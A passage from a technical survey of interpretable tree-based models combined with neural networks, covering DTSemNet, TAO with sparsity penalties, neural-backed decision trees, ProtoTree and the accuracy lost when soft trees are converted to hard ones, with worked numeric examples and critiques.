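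2. Each linear unit feeds two ReLU units, which compute ReLU(I_i) and ReLU(−I_i). One of them equals the size of I_i, and the other is zero.
3. Each leaf has a score, which adds up the ReLU units with weights of 0 or 1. If the path to the leaf turns left at node i, the score leaves out ReLU(I_i). If the path turns right there, the score leaves out ReLU(−I_i). For nodes that aren't on the path, the score includes both.

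The weights in the third layer encode the shape of the tree and stay fixed during training, which changes only the weights w_i and constants b_i in the first layer. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, the conference version, gives their number as k(n + 1) for k internal nodes and n features, the same as in the tree itself. After training, a user can copy the trained values back into an ordinary tree.

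Take a tree with a root and two children. For one input, the root has I_0 = 2, the left child has I_1 = −1 and the right child has I_2 = 0.5. The tree goes right at the root and right again at the right child, so it picks the rightmost leaf. The six ReLU units give 2 and 0 for the root, 0 and 1 for the left child, and 0.5 and 0 for the right child. Their total is 3.5, and each leaf's score is this total minus the terms it leaves out:

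| Leaf | Terms left out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | ReLU(I_0) = 2 and ReLU(I_1) = 0 | 1.5 |
| left, right | ReLU(I_0) = 2 and ReLU(−I_1) = 1 | 0.5 |
| right, left | ReLU(−I_0) = 0 and ReLU(I_2) = 0.5 | 3.0 |
| right, right | ReLU(−I_0) = 0 and ReLU(−I_2) = 0 | 3.5 |

The rightmost leaf has the highest score, as it should. The proof that this always happens is short. Let S be the sum of the sizes of all the I_i, which is also the sum of all the ReLU units. At each node on its path, a leaf leaves out the unit for the wrong direction. If the input goes the way the leaf requires, that unit is zero and the leaf loses nothing. If the input goes the other way, the unit is positive and the leaf loses the size of I_i. The leaf that the tree selects has every turn right, so its score is S. Any other leaf has at least one turn wrong, so its score is below S. (The theorem excludes inputs that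 lie exactly on a boundary, where some I_i is zero.)

The proof in the journal version has a small error. It gives the score of each of the other leaves as S minus a single term, which is true only if the leaf has exactly one wrong turn. The second leaf in the table has two, so its score is 3.5 − 2 − 1. The conference version uses an inequality that covers this case, and the theorem still holds.

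A small change to a test usually leaves the winning leaf the same but changes the scores, which gives gradient descent the slope that an ordinary hard tree lacks. Suppose each leaf in the example has its own class and the correct class belongs to the third leaf. Softmax turns the four scores into probabilities of about 0.08, 0.03, 0.34 and 0.56. Every score except the third includes ReLU(I_2), so lowering I_2 reduces all the competing scores. With the usual loss (the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability), the slope with respect to I_2 is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, so gradient descent lowers I_2. Once I_2 falls below zero, the tree turns left at that node and reaches the correct leaf.

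When several leaves share a class, the class takes the highest of their scores. Before training, the designer chooses the tree's depth and assigns a class to each leaf, for example by ending each branch with a small subtree that has one leaf per class. Training then learns tests that send inputs to suitable leaves. Trees that predict numbers also need annealed Top-k training, because choosing a single leaf's formula would again block the gradient.

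Panda and colleagues accurately call the method approximation-free, in contrast to the straight-through estimator. Gradient descent on DTSemNet can still settle on a mediocre solution, as it can for any neural classifier. The theorem guarantees only that the network and the tree choose the same leaf, while the loss also depends on how large the scores are. Multiplying a node's weights and constant by ten, for example, would change the loss but not the tree.

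### Networks that are already trees

DTSemNet starts with a tree and builds a matching network. Lee and Jaakkola show that the reverse is also possible for what they call locally constant networks, each of which is equivalent to an oblique tree.

The argument begins with an ordinary ReLU network. Each unit is either on, when it passes its input along, or off, when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The on-off pattern therefore divides the input space into regions with straight boundaries. A locally constant network uses only this pattern to look up its prediction in a table, so it gives the same prediction everywhere within a region.

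To see the tree, consider a network with one unit per layer, in which each unit receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier units. Lee and Jaakkola give an example with two units. The first computes z_1 = x_1 − x_2 + 1. The second computes

z_2 = −4x_1 + x_2 + 4 + 4·ReLU(z_1)

If the first unit is off, the last term is zero and the second unit tests whether −4x_1 + x_2 + 4 is at least zero. If the first unit is on, the last term is 4x_1 − 4x_2 + 4, so the second unit tests whether −3x_2 + 8 is at least zero. The first unit is the root of a tree, and the second unit acts as both of its children, with a different test on each side. The four on/off patterns of the two units are the leaves.

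Each extra unit adds a level, so M units produce a tree with up to 2^M leaves. Ten units give up to 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests. The tests can't all be independent, because so few units generate them. In the example, the weights of the two children are (−4, 1) and (0, −3), and their difference, (4, −4), is four times the root's weights of (1, −1). A network with M units can therefore represent only some of the trees of depth M. Locally constant networks and oblique trees can represent the same functions, though often at very different sizes. The general proof that any oblique tree has an equivalent network uses one unit for every test.

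This result weakens a common argument for oblique trees. A locally constant network with 20 units is strictly an oblique tree, with a single path for each input and a constant answer in each leaf, but it can have more than a million leaves. A standard ReLU network predicts with its output and not just its on-off pattern, so it computes a linear function within each region, and the same construction makes it an oblique tree with expert leaves. These networks are hard to read, so being an oblique tree is not enough to make a model readable. A person can read a tree because it has few tests and each test is simple, and designers have to ensure each separately. Lee and Jaakkola recommend small networks when the aim is to convert them into trees that people can interpret.

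### Training a tree one node at a time

TAO, by Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, trains a tree without passing gradients through it. It starts with a complete tree, which can come from CART or have random tests, and repeatedly improves the nodes while keeping the rest of the tree fixed.

Each training example follows a single path through the tree, so nodes on separate branches, such as any two at the same depth, handle different examples. Because the total error is a sum over examples, TAO can improve all the nodes at one depth independently, and even at the same time.

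The other observation is that choosing a test for a single node is an ordinary two-class problem. Suppose 100 past applicants reach a node. With the subtrees below it fixed, TAO computes what the tree would predict for each applicant on the left and on the right. Perhaps 60 get the correct prediction on both sides and 10 get the wrong one on both. The node's test makes no difference to these 70, so TAO ignores them. Of the other 30, suppose 18 get the correct prediction only on the left and 12 only on the right. TAO labels the 18 "left" and the 12 "right", then fits a linear classifier to separate them. If the classifier sorts 27 of the 30 correctly, the tree gets 13 of the 100 applicants wrong, and no test at this node could reduce that below 10.

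A full pass goes from the bottom of the tree to the root:

1. At each leaf, set the class to the commonest one among the examples that arrive there.
2. At each internal node one level up, label the examples for which the direction matters, and fit a linear classifier to them.
3. Move up a level and repeat until the root is done.
4. Send all the training examples through the new tree and start again at the bottom.

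Unlike CART, TAO revisits the root after the lower levels have changed, and it works directly to reduce the errors of the whole tree. Each pass takes at most as much computation as fitting one linear classifier to the entire dataset for each level of the tree, because the nodes at each depth divide the training data among them. In Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's experiments, about seven passes were usually enough.

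Finding the linear test with the fewest errors is very hard, so TAO uses a standard approximation such as logistic regression. TAO can ensure that the training objective never gets worse by rejecting any new test that doesn't improve on the old one. However, it stops when no single step helps, and the resulting tree isn't guaranteed to be close to the best.

### How the penalty removes features

Without further measures, TAO and DTSemNet both give nonzero weights to nearly every feature at every node. TAO counters this by adding an ℓ1 penalty to the error, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The user chooses λ.

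The absolute value matters because it produces exact zeros. A penalty on the squared weight becomes very weak as the weight approaches zero, so small weights shrink but survive. The ℓ1 penalty pulls just as hard on a weight of 0.01 as on a weight of 10, and a weight stays above zero only if the data pull harder in the other direction. In the simplest case, where each weight has its own best value a and the cost of departing from it is ½(w − a)², the penalised solution is

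w = a − λ if a > λ, w = a + λ if a < −λ, and w = 0 otherwise

Suppose the best unpenalised weights are 0.60 for income, −0.55 for debt, 0.08 for age and −0.03 for the number of children. With λ = 0.1, they become 0.50, −0.45, 0 and 0, so the test involves only income and debt. The rule also shrinks the remaining two weights, but their ratio stays roughly the same.

If the penalty removes every weight at a node, the node sends all its examples the same way and TAO deletes it. Raising λ therefore reduces both the number of features per test and the number of tests. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali demonstrated this on the MNIST digits, with trees that test the raw pixels. They started with an oblique CART tree and increased the penalty step by step:

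| Tree | Tests | Share of weights that are nonzero | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique CART tree, before TAO | 410 | 6.65% | 11.03% |
| After TAO with a moderate penalty | 37 | 0.95% | 5.69% |
| After TAO with a strong penalty | 16 | 0.22% | 10.19% |

From the first tree to the second, the size fell by more than 90% and the error nearly halved. Most of the accuracy gain came from better training, not sparsity, since a very light penalty had already reduced the error to 5.66% with 230 tests. Simplifying the tree from 230 tests to 37 lost almost no accuracy.

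The researchers call the smallest tree "eminently interpretable". One of its nodes separates 3s from 5s by a short vertical stroke, and another separates 4s from 9s by a horizontal stroke at the top. But the tree misclassifies about one digit in ten, nearly twice the error rate of the 37-test tree.

Making weights sparse is harder when gradient descent trains the whole tree. *NSOTree* (2023), a neural oblique tree for predicting survival times, reports that adding the ℓ1 penalty directly to the loss made training unstable. It instead applies the shrinking rule above, known as soft thresholding, to the weights. TAO avoids the problem because each node is a separate linear classifier, and reliable software for fitting those with an ℓ1 penalty has existed for years.

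TAO's penalty leaves the most features in the tests near the top of the tree, which makes explanations harder to read because every one starts at the root. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, by Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, explains and corrects this. The error at a node is a sum over the examples that reach it, but the penalty doesn't depend on how many there are. The penalty therefore counts ten times as much per example at a deep node with 6,000 examples as at a root with 60,000. The correction multiplies the penalty at each node by N^α, where N is the number of examples there. Setting α = 0 gives the original method, and α = 1 makes the penalty per example equal at all nodes.

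### Does a long sum mean anything?

The objection to oblique splits is that a weighted sum of thirty features in different units has no plain meaning. The individual weights are hard to interpret too. When two features rise and fall together, such as income and savings, training can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on the predictions, so a small weight doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is unimportant.

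Supporters of oblique trees largely agree that oblique splits are hard to interpret. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali say that most trees in use are axis-aligned partly because nodes that involve every feature are hard to read. *NSOTree* says that it is hard to separate the importance of one feature from that of the others, and Laack makes the same point about the trees that CART-LC and OC1 produce. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) notes that nobody can plot the boundary of a test with more than two features, so a drawing helps only with very short sums.

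Their answer is to make the sums sparse. If a test is reduced to 0.50 × income − 0.45 × debt > 10, with both amounts in thousands, a reader can rearrange it as income > 20 + 0.9 × debt, an income threshold that rises with debt. A loan officer can understand and dispute that. The answer is convincing when the two features share a unit. It is less convincing for balance and age, because the test still sets an exchange rate between money and years, though people can at least discuss a single rate.

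A tree with short sums may still be hard to understand if every test uses different features. Ten tests with two features each can involve twenty features or only two, and the second tree is far easier for a person to learn. In *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees*, Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues (2019) therefore aim to reduce the number of features both within each split and across the whole tree. They describe sparsity as a proxy for interpretability, which is fair, since a count of features doesn't measure whether anyone understands them.

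The ℓ1 penalty also does not fix how many features will remain. A user can set a firm limit, as Laack does, but then the training method must choose which features to combine. *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) proves that the computing time needed to reach the rate of learning it analyses grows at least in proportion to the number of possible combinations. With 100 features, there are 161,700 ways to choose three and about 75 million ways to choose five.

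A "sparse" test can still have many weights. In a tree that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained on 400 features from an image network, the eleven tests had between 32 and 219 nonzero weights each. A person can't realistically work through a sum of 219 terms by hand, let alone say what the total stands for. The digit trees avoid part of this difficulty because all pixels are in the same unit and a person can view the weights as a picture, which isn't possible for a table of patient records.

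DTSemNet has no sparsity penalty. For control tasks, its developers, Panda and colleagues, rely on the number of features already being small, and their discrete-action tasks had at most 32. On MNIST, they used 780 pixels and a tree with eight levels, whose 255 tests have nearly 200,000 weights in total. They describe the method as unsuitable for high-dimensional inputs such as images, because a tree needs so many leaves to capture complex shapes that it loses its advantages.

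## The case for placing the tree on learned features

Handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify, yet DTSemNet needed nearly 200,000 weights to test their pixels. Designers who work with photographs rarely have the tree test pixels. They first run a backbone, usually a convolutional network, and place the tree on the learned features it produces, and the tree makes the decision from those features.

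### Why raw pixels defeat both kinds of split

An axis-aligned split on an image tests the brightness of a single pixel. If the camera moves a little, another part of the scene falls on that pixel, and the split can give a different result even though the photograph still shows the same cat.

An oblique split uses many pixels at once and works like a template, with positive weights where the image should be bright and negative weights where it should be dark. If two images both pass the test w·x > b, their average passes too, because its weighted sum lies halfway between theirs. A photograph of a black cat on a white floor and its negative average to a blank grey image, so any single oblique test that accepts both cats also accepts the blank image. A tree can have separate templates for dark cats, pale cats, large cats and cats on the left, but there are soon too many combinations to manage.

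A convolutional network avoids much of this difficulty. It applies the same small filters at every position in the image and combines their responses over several layers, so a filter for whiskers responds wherever the whiskers are.

Learned features greatly reduce a tree's error, even on digits. The 37-test TAO tree on raw MNIST pixels had a test error of 5.69%. Hada and colleagues trained a TAO tree on 800 features from LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and reached 1.46% with 13 tests. LeNet-5 itself had an error of 0.61%. Photographs are much harder to classify. In the CIFAR-10 results Tanno and colleagues collected, a forest of 2,000 trees without learned features misclassified 50.17% of the images.

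### Deep neural decision forests

*Deep Neural Decision Forests* (Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues, 2015) attached an ensemble of soft trees to a full-size image network. The last layer of the network outputs one number f_i(x) for each internal node of each tree, and σ(f_i(x)) is the node's routing probability. Ten trees with five levels of tests have 310 internal nodes and so need 310 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the features in the layer below, which makes every router a soft oblique split on learned features. Gradients pass through the routers into the earlier layers, so the network learns features that suit the trees.

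The leaves are fixed, and they learn their class distributions without gradient descent. As long as the routers stay the same, finding the best distributions is a convex problem, which means that training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. For each training image x with correct class y, the method divides one unit of credit among the leaves:

credit_ℓ = P_ℓ(x)·Q_ℓ(y) / [P_1(x)·Q_1(y) + … + P_L(x)·Q_L(y)]

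Here P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, and Q_ℓ(y) is the probability that leaf ℓ assigns to class y. Suppose a picture of a cat reaches leaf A with probability 0.8 and leaf B with probability 0.2, and the leaves currently assign "cat" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.18, so A gets 0.40/0.58 = 0.69 of the credit and B gets 0.31. For each leaf, the method adds up the credit for every class and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Training alternates between this step and gradient descent on the network, so each round goes through the data twice.

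On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model's top five guesses did not include the correct class for 7.84% of images, compared with 10.07% for GoogLeNet, the network that Kontschieder and colleagues adapted.

The result was strong evidence for joining trees to deep networks, but little evidence that the combination is interpretable. The forest averages many soft trees, so no single path explains a prediction. *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests* (Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht, 2019) objects that this design loses a main attraction of decision trees, the way they route each sample.

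### Neural-backed decision trees

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, build a single tree from the parts of an image classifier that someone has already trained. Such a classifier ends in a linear layer with one weight vector w_k for each class k. The layer computes a score w_k·x from the learned features x and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural-backed decision tree arranges the same weight vectors in a hierarchy:

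1. A clustering algorithm scales every w_k to length 1 and merges the most similar classes, then the most similar groups, until only one group remains. The order of the merges determines the shape of the tree.
2. Each internal node gets the average of the weight vectors of all the classes below it.
3. To choose between two children with vectors n_1 and n_2, a node computes n_1·x and n_2·x and turns them into probabilities with softmax.
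4. The tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and predicts the class whose leaf has the highest product.

Each node is therefore an oblique split on learned features, with weights n_1 − n_2. A weighted sum with averaged weights equals the average of the separate weighted sums, so a node that separates animals from vehicles compares the average score of the animal classes with that of the vehicle classes.

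If a network gives scores of 4 to cat, −3 to dog, 1 to car and 1 to truck, it would predict "cat" on its own. The tree's root compares the animals' average score of 0.5 with the vehicles' average of 1, so it gives vehicles a probability of 0.62. Hard inference would take the vehicle branch and could no longer reach "cat". But the animal node gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, while the vehicle node is evenly divided. The path probabilities are therefore 0.38 for cat and 0.31 each for car and truck, so step 4 still gives "cat". Wan and colleagues call this use of path probabilities soft inference. Because each class has exactly one leaf, taking the most probable leaf and averaging all the leaves always give the same class.

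A standard classifier learns to separate single classes, and nothing in its training makes the averages of whole groups useful. Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further with a second term in the loss:

J = β·(−log of the network's probability for the correct class) + ω·(−log of the tree's path probability for the correct class)

The weight ω starts at zero and grows during training, because the averages are uninformative while the class weights are still close to random. The second term improves accuracy considerably when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a tree on the ResNet18 network reached 61.93% accuracy without the term and 77.09% with it.

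Wan and colleagues also report that their loss beats hierarchical softmax, which adds a separate loss at each node on the path and reached 74.09%. But in the formulas they give, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The difference in results presumably comes from how they weighted or implemented the terms.

The node names come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. A program labels each node with the most specific concept that covers all the classes below it, so the parent of "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". The labels don't affect the predictions. Wan and colleagues also tried WordNet's own hierarchy as the tree, but it groups classes by meaning rather than by appearance. For example, it puts birds closer to cats than to planes, although birds and planes often share a background of sky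 in photographs. The WordNet tree reached 74.08% accuracy on CIFAR-100, three points below the tree built from the network's weights.

The table gives accuracies from 2020, including on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The "retrained network" is the original classifier, without the tree, after training with the extra loss term.

| Backbone and dataset | Original network | Retrained network | Tree, likeliest leaf | Tree, one path |
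|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.97% | not given | 94.82% | 94.50% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | 74.29% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 66.55% | 64.23% | 61.60% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.62% | not given | 97.55% | 97.55% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% | 64.39% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the trees match or outperform modern networks. The trees do match or outperform the original networks, but the extra training improved the networks too. Compared with its retrained backbone, the ResNet18 tree is only 0.1 points ahead on CIFAR-100 and is 2.3 points behind on TinyImageNet. The accuracies for the most likely leaf also depend on every node in the tree. When prediction follows a single path, as a reader would want to, the ResNet18 tree is less accurate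 than the original network on all three datasets.

Still, a tree that comes within a point or two of its backbone was a big improvement. When Wan and colleagues put a deep neural decision forest on ResNet18, it reached only 44.56% accuracy on TinyImageNet. In their largest test, on ImageNet, their tree reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for its backbone, a small version of EfficientNet.

### ProtoTree and tests for image patches

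The nodes of a neural-backed tree still test long weighted sums of unnamed features. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replace each sum with something a person can point to in a picture. Each node of their ProtoTree stores a prototype, which stands for a small image patch, and tests whether any part of the image resembles it. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager because the photograph contains a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

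The backbone turns an image into a grid of cells, each with a list of D features that describe one area of the image. A prototype is also a list of D numbers. The node measures the Euclidean distance between its prototype and every cell and keeps the smallest, d_i(x). It then goes right with probability

p_i(x) = exp(−d_i(x))

A perfect match gives a probability of 1, a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05. Because only the closest cell counts, the matching patch can be anywhere in the image. If the tree takes the likelier branch at each node, an image goes right whenever one of its cells lies within ln 2 (about 0.69) of the prototype. The boundary around the prototype is a sphere with the same radius at every node, so the split is neither axis-aligned nor oblique.

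ProtoTree starts with a backbone already trained to classify images, then uses gradient descent to adjust the backbone and the prototypes together. It updates the leaves with the credit rule of Kontschieder and colleagues, but does so after every small batch of images instead of in a separate pass, which roughly halves the training time. Nauta and colleagues also tried training the leaves by gradient descent and got worse results.

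Three further steps make the trained tree easier to read:

1. Pruning removes leaves that hardly favour any class. With 200 classes, a leaf that gives each of them about 0.5% contributes nothing. If all the leaves of a subtree go, its tests go as well.
2. A program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from any training image, so that it can display the prototype as a piece of a real photograph.
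3. The soft tree becomes a hard one.

On a dataset of 200 bird species, the pruned ProtoTree had about 200 prototypes, and an average image was compared with only 8 of them. ProtoPNet, an earlier model, learned 10 prototypes for each species and compared every image with all 2,000. ProtoTree needs fewer partly because the absence of a patch also counts as evidence, and because several species can share a prototype. Nauta and colleagues report that ProtoTree was more accurate than ProtoPNet, but they had to combine five trees to compete with the best models on birds and cars, which gives a reader five times as much to study.

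### Learning features along the branches

The designs above compute all the features before the first test. Adaptive neural trees compute them gradually, with small networks on the branches, so images of animals and images of vehicles can go through different filters once the tree has separated them.

Tanno and colleagues grow the tree from the root. At each leaf they try adding a router that splits the leaf in two and, separately, adding a layer of filters to the branch that leads to it. They train only the new parts and keep the change that most reduces the loss on held-out images, or leave the leaf alone if neither helps. When the tree stops growing, they adjust all of it by gradient descent.

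The best tree in "Adaptive Neural Trees" (2019) had an error of 8.31% on CIFAR-10 without pre-training. A version without filters on the branches had an error of 39.29%, even though its routers were still small convolutional networks. A version without routers, which is an ordinary network, had an error of only 9.29%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the learned features, and the tree structure added about one point. Pre-training reduced the tree's error to 6.72%, close to the 6.43% of ResNet-110, a much deeper network.

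One of these trees separated natural objects from man-made ones and then road vehicles from other vehicles. But a reader has to make sense of different features on every branch. Li and colleagues add that the number of parameters roughly doubles with each level, and that the upper nodes have to route images before the network has computed good features for them.

### Which split suits features without names

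The main argument for axis-aligned splits is that a person can understand a threshold on income or age. Feature 4,017 of an image network has no similarly clear meaning, so a test on it alone is no easier to understand than a test on several features. The choice of split then depends mainly on accuracy and tree size.

Hada and colleagues compared several classifiers on 8,192 features from VGG16, a convolutional network. They used photographs from 16 ImageNet classes, with 3,200 test images. VGG16 itself had a test error of 6.79%.

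| Classifier on the VGG16 features | Test error | Tests | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse oblique tree, lowest error | 7.63% | 25 | 4,423 |
| Sparse oblique tree, moderate penalty | 7.91% | 19 | 1,366 |
| Sparse oblique tree, strong penalty | 9.56% | 15 | 408 |
| Axis-aligned CART tree | 21.34% | 690 | 619 |
| Linear classifier without a penalty | 8.04% | none | 8,192 |

They also trained a sparse linear classifier, which had an error of 9.84%. They compare it with their most accurate tree, which had an error of 7.63%, but the tree that is as sparse as the linear classifier had an error of 7.91%. On this fairer comparison, the tree has a modest advantage of 1.9 points, or about 62 test images. The CART tree is far worse than every other model in both error and size.

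The comparison changes both the type of split and the training algorithm, because the oblique trees came from TAO and the axis-aligned tree came from CART. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán separate the two effects by also training an axis-aligned tree with TAO. On LeNet-5 features for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, CART had a test error of 23.4%. The axis-aligned tree from TAO had 21.8%, still with 4,400 nodes, while a sparse oblique tree from TAO had 11.7% with only 11 tests and 12 leaves. Better training of the axis-aligned tree therefore accounted for less than 2 of the roughly 12 points between CART and the oblique tree, and the type of split accounted for most of the rest.

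Wan and colleagues found that a classic decision tree on ResNet18 features reached 93.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than a point below the neural-backed tree. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap grew to nearly 13 points. Splits on single features can evidently be enough when a strong backbone has only a few classes to separate. Oblique splits help only if the training method can find good weights. The oblique trees that Wan and colleagues trained with the older OC1 method reached 38.67% on CIFAR-100 and 15.63% on TinyImageNet, far below the classic tree.

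Hada and colleagues also tested whether the individual features matter. They multiplied the features by a matrix that mixes them without losing information. A tree with unrestricted weights can undo the mixing, and its error stayed the same. Sparse trees did worse because the mixing spreads each original feature over thousands of new ones. Their error was 11.34% with about 335 mixed features, compared with 9.56% with 408 original ones. VGG16's own features therefore carry some information separately or in small groups, even though nobody has named them. This justifies making the oblique splits sparse. Hada and colleagues later used such groups of neurons to switch the network's predictions from one class to another.

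The short list of features is less useful to a reader than it was for raw pixels, where the weights formed visible strokes. For the tree on VGG16 features, a picture of the weights looks like random specks because the order of the features is arbitrary.

### The sceptics' case

Li and colleagues are not surprised that a neural-backed tree nearly matches ResNet18. The tree replaces only the last of the network's 18 layers, so the backbone still does most of the processing. The tree shows how the model gets from features to a class, but the steps from pixels to features remain as hard to follow as before.

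Hada and colleagues' figures support this objection. A single linear layer on the VGG16 features had an error of 8.04%, so the backbone had separated the classes almost completely before any tree was added. The objection is stronger for neural-backed trees, whose tests only average the class scores that the network would compute anyway. If the root gives "animal" a probability of 90%, a reader learns that the animal classes scored higher on average, but not why.

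The routers are a second problem, since Li and colleagues regard most of them as small black boxes. They rated twelve designs from 1991 to 2022, and only ProtoTree and a later model based on it had routers they considered transparent. Both run on a backbone's features, so none of the twelve combined transparent routers with an explanation that starts from the raw input. The rating standard is strict, since Li and colleagues did not count even the simple linear routers of early trees, which used named inputs, as transparent. Supporters of sparse oblique splits would call those trees readable.

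A third problem is that the label on a node may not describe what the node does. A WordNet label summarises the classes below the node, but the node may separate them by colour, shape or background. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples of groups that WordNet has no word for, such as pencils and wires (both cylindrical) or fish and boats (both in water). When they ran photographs of seashores through a tree that had not been trained on that class, 88% ended up among vehicles with blue surroundings. The photographs showed no vehicles, so the branch was responding at least partly to the water.

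The hierarchy also varies with the network. Wan and colleagues' tree for WideResNet put all the animals together, but their tree for the less accurate ResNet10 grouped frogs and cats with airplanes. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) used a different method to derive hierarchies from networks. Its hierarchy for ResNet10 was identical to Wan and colleagues' tree for WideResNet, but its hierarchy for WideResNet was different. Two methods may therefore give different descriptions of how the same network organises the classes.

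Li and colleagues' comparison of fixed and expert leaves on CIFAR-10 belongs to a larger set of experiments, which suggest that the readable parts of a tree cost accuracy. They started with a large binary tree that had fixed leaves and small convolutional networks as routers, trained it with soft inference, and pruned the branches that few images reached. They then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
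|---|---|
| Gradient descent sets the fixed leaves, in place of the credit rule | Lower, and the worst result for any type of leaf |
| A whole VGG-13 network in every router | Slightly higher, with an enormous increase in parameters |
| Features from a middle layer of VGG-13, in place of raw images | Much higher |
| Expert leaves, in place of fixed leaves | Much higher |
| Expert leaves, with a search for the best architecture | Highest of all, but the tree shrank to one branch |

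The first row matches what Nauta and colleagues found. Li and colleagues suggest that fixed leaves are hard to train by gradient descent because they don't depend on anything the network computes from the image.

The collapse to a single branch is the most damaging result, because it implies that a model without branches suited the task best. Li and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in another group's search method, and that group confirmed it. They think that an ordinary classifier is enough for CIFAR-10 and that routing only complicates training. However, Tanno and colleagues found that removing the routers raised the error on the same dataset by a point. The two groups used different search procedures, and ten classes are a small test for a hierarchy, so the collapse doesn't show that branching is useless in general. But it does show that a search for accuracy alone may remove the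 branches that people want to read.

### Replies to the sceptics

Wan and colleagues surveyed people about the explanations and also proposed a way to check the labels. Someone guesses what a node separates, such as animals from vehicles, and then collects images of classes that were absent from training. If most of the new animals and vehicles go to the expected sides, the guess is good. Otherwise, the person tries another. At the root of the WideResNet tree, between 80% and 95% of the unseen images went to the expected side. For a ResNet18 tree and a broader set of 71 unseen classes, the figure was 74.79%, compared with 66.08% when the original network's predictions decided the group. The label was therefore informative but wrong for about a quarter of the images. The check can only test descriptions that someone has already thought of.

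Wan and colleagues also argue that interpretability rises with accuracy here, because more accurate networks give more sensible hierarchies. Their evidence is a comparison of two networks, WideResNet and ResNet10, which is too little to establish a trend.

ProtoTree addresses the complaint about black-box routers more directly, since each node can show the patch that it compares with the image. Li and colleagues recommend that others follow its example, but they caution that one patch can hardly represent everything that distinguishes a class, and in their own experiments some prototypes landed on the background instead of the object. Each node also compares lists of features, and nothing explains how the backbone computes those features from pixels. A reader who sees a patch of red chest can't tell whether the node responds to the colour, the texture of the feathers or the curve of the outline.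 Li and colleagues suggest using prototypes at several stages of the network, so that the explanation would begin closer to the pixels.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's hybrid of a convolutional network and a sparse oblique tree offers a newer reply. Because each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only one region of the image, called its receptive field, a program can map the areas that affect any node's decision. It multiplies the receptive field of each neuron in the node's test by the size of that neuron's weight, then adds up the results. One node on Fashion-MNIST separates bags from sneakers with 32 of the 400 features, and its map is concentrated at the top left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. Another separates trousers from T-shirts by the space between the legs.

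These maps supply the link that the sceptics found missing between the tree's tests and the pixels, but they show only the location of a feature. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán accept that a feature's precise meaning is still difficult to determine, and Hada and colleagues call determining it an open research problem.

The hybrid is also compact. The tree has 1,298 nonzero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaces, and its error is only about one percentage point higher. Its developers can't yet train the tree and the backbone together, because a hard tree gives the backbone no useful gradient. They don't see this as a limitation when the aim is to understand an existing network. But it means that, unlike in ProtoTree, the features never adapt to make the tree's tests easier to read.

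## What is lost when a soft tree or a network becomes a hard tree

Soft trees train well with gradient descent, but hard trees provide almost no gradient, so many designers train a soft tree or an ordinary network and then convert it to a hard tree. The hard tree is easier to follow because each input takes one path, whereas a reader of a soft tree has to follow every path at once. However, the hard tree may behave differently from the trained model, and designers disagree about how much is lost.

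*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference in readability with two trees for CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The root of the hard tree tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. The root of the soft tree computes σ(−1.14s_0 − 0.30s_1 + 0.94s_2 + 0.11s_3 + 0.99) from four measurements, and the result is only a probability.

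### Two separate changes

Hardening a tree can replace the routing probabilities with a single path, and it can also replace a weighted sum of many features with a test on one feature. Silva and colleagues' conversion makes both changes. Designers who accept oblique splits need to make only the first.

Take the earlier node that tests whether 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 exceeds 3. Suppose its steepness is 1, its left leaf outputs 0 and its right leaf outputs 10. For an input with both features equal to 4, the three versions of the node give very different outputs:

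| Version of the node | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, two features | The sum is 1.4 above the threshold, so the probability of going right is 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Hard, two features | 4.4 is above 3, so the input goes right | 10 |
| Hard, one feature | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 is below 3, so the input goes left | 0 |

Taking a single path exaggerates the answer, and dropping a feature reverses it. Confident routing prevents only the first error. If the steepness were 20, the soft node would already output almost exactly 10, so taking a single path would change almost nothing, but dropping x_2 would still send the input the wrong way.

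Neural-backed trees keep all their weights, so they give some evidence of the effect of the first change alone. On CIFAR-100, following a single path lowered their accuracy by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. The control experiments below show much larger losses, but they make both changes at once, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Hardened soft trees in control tasks

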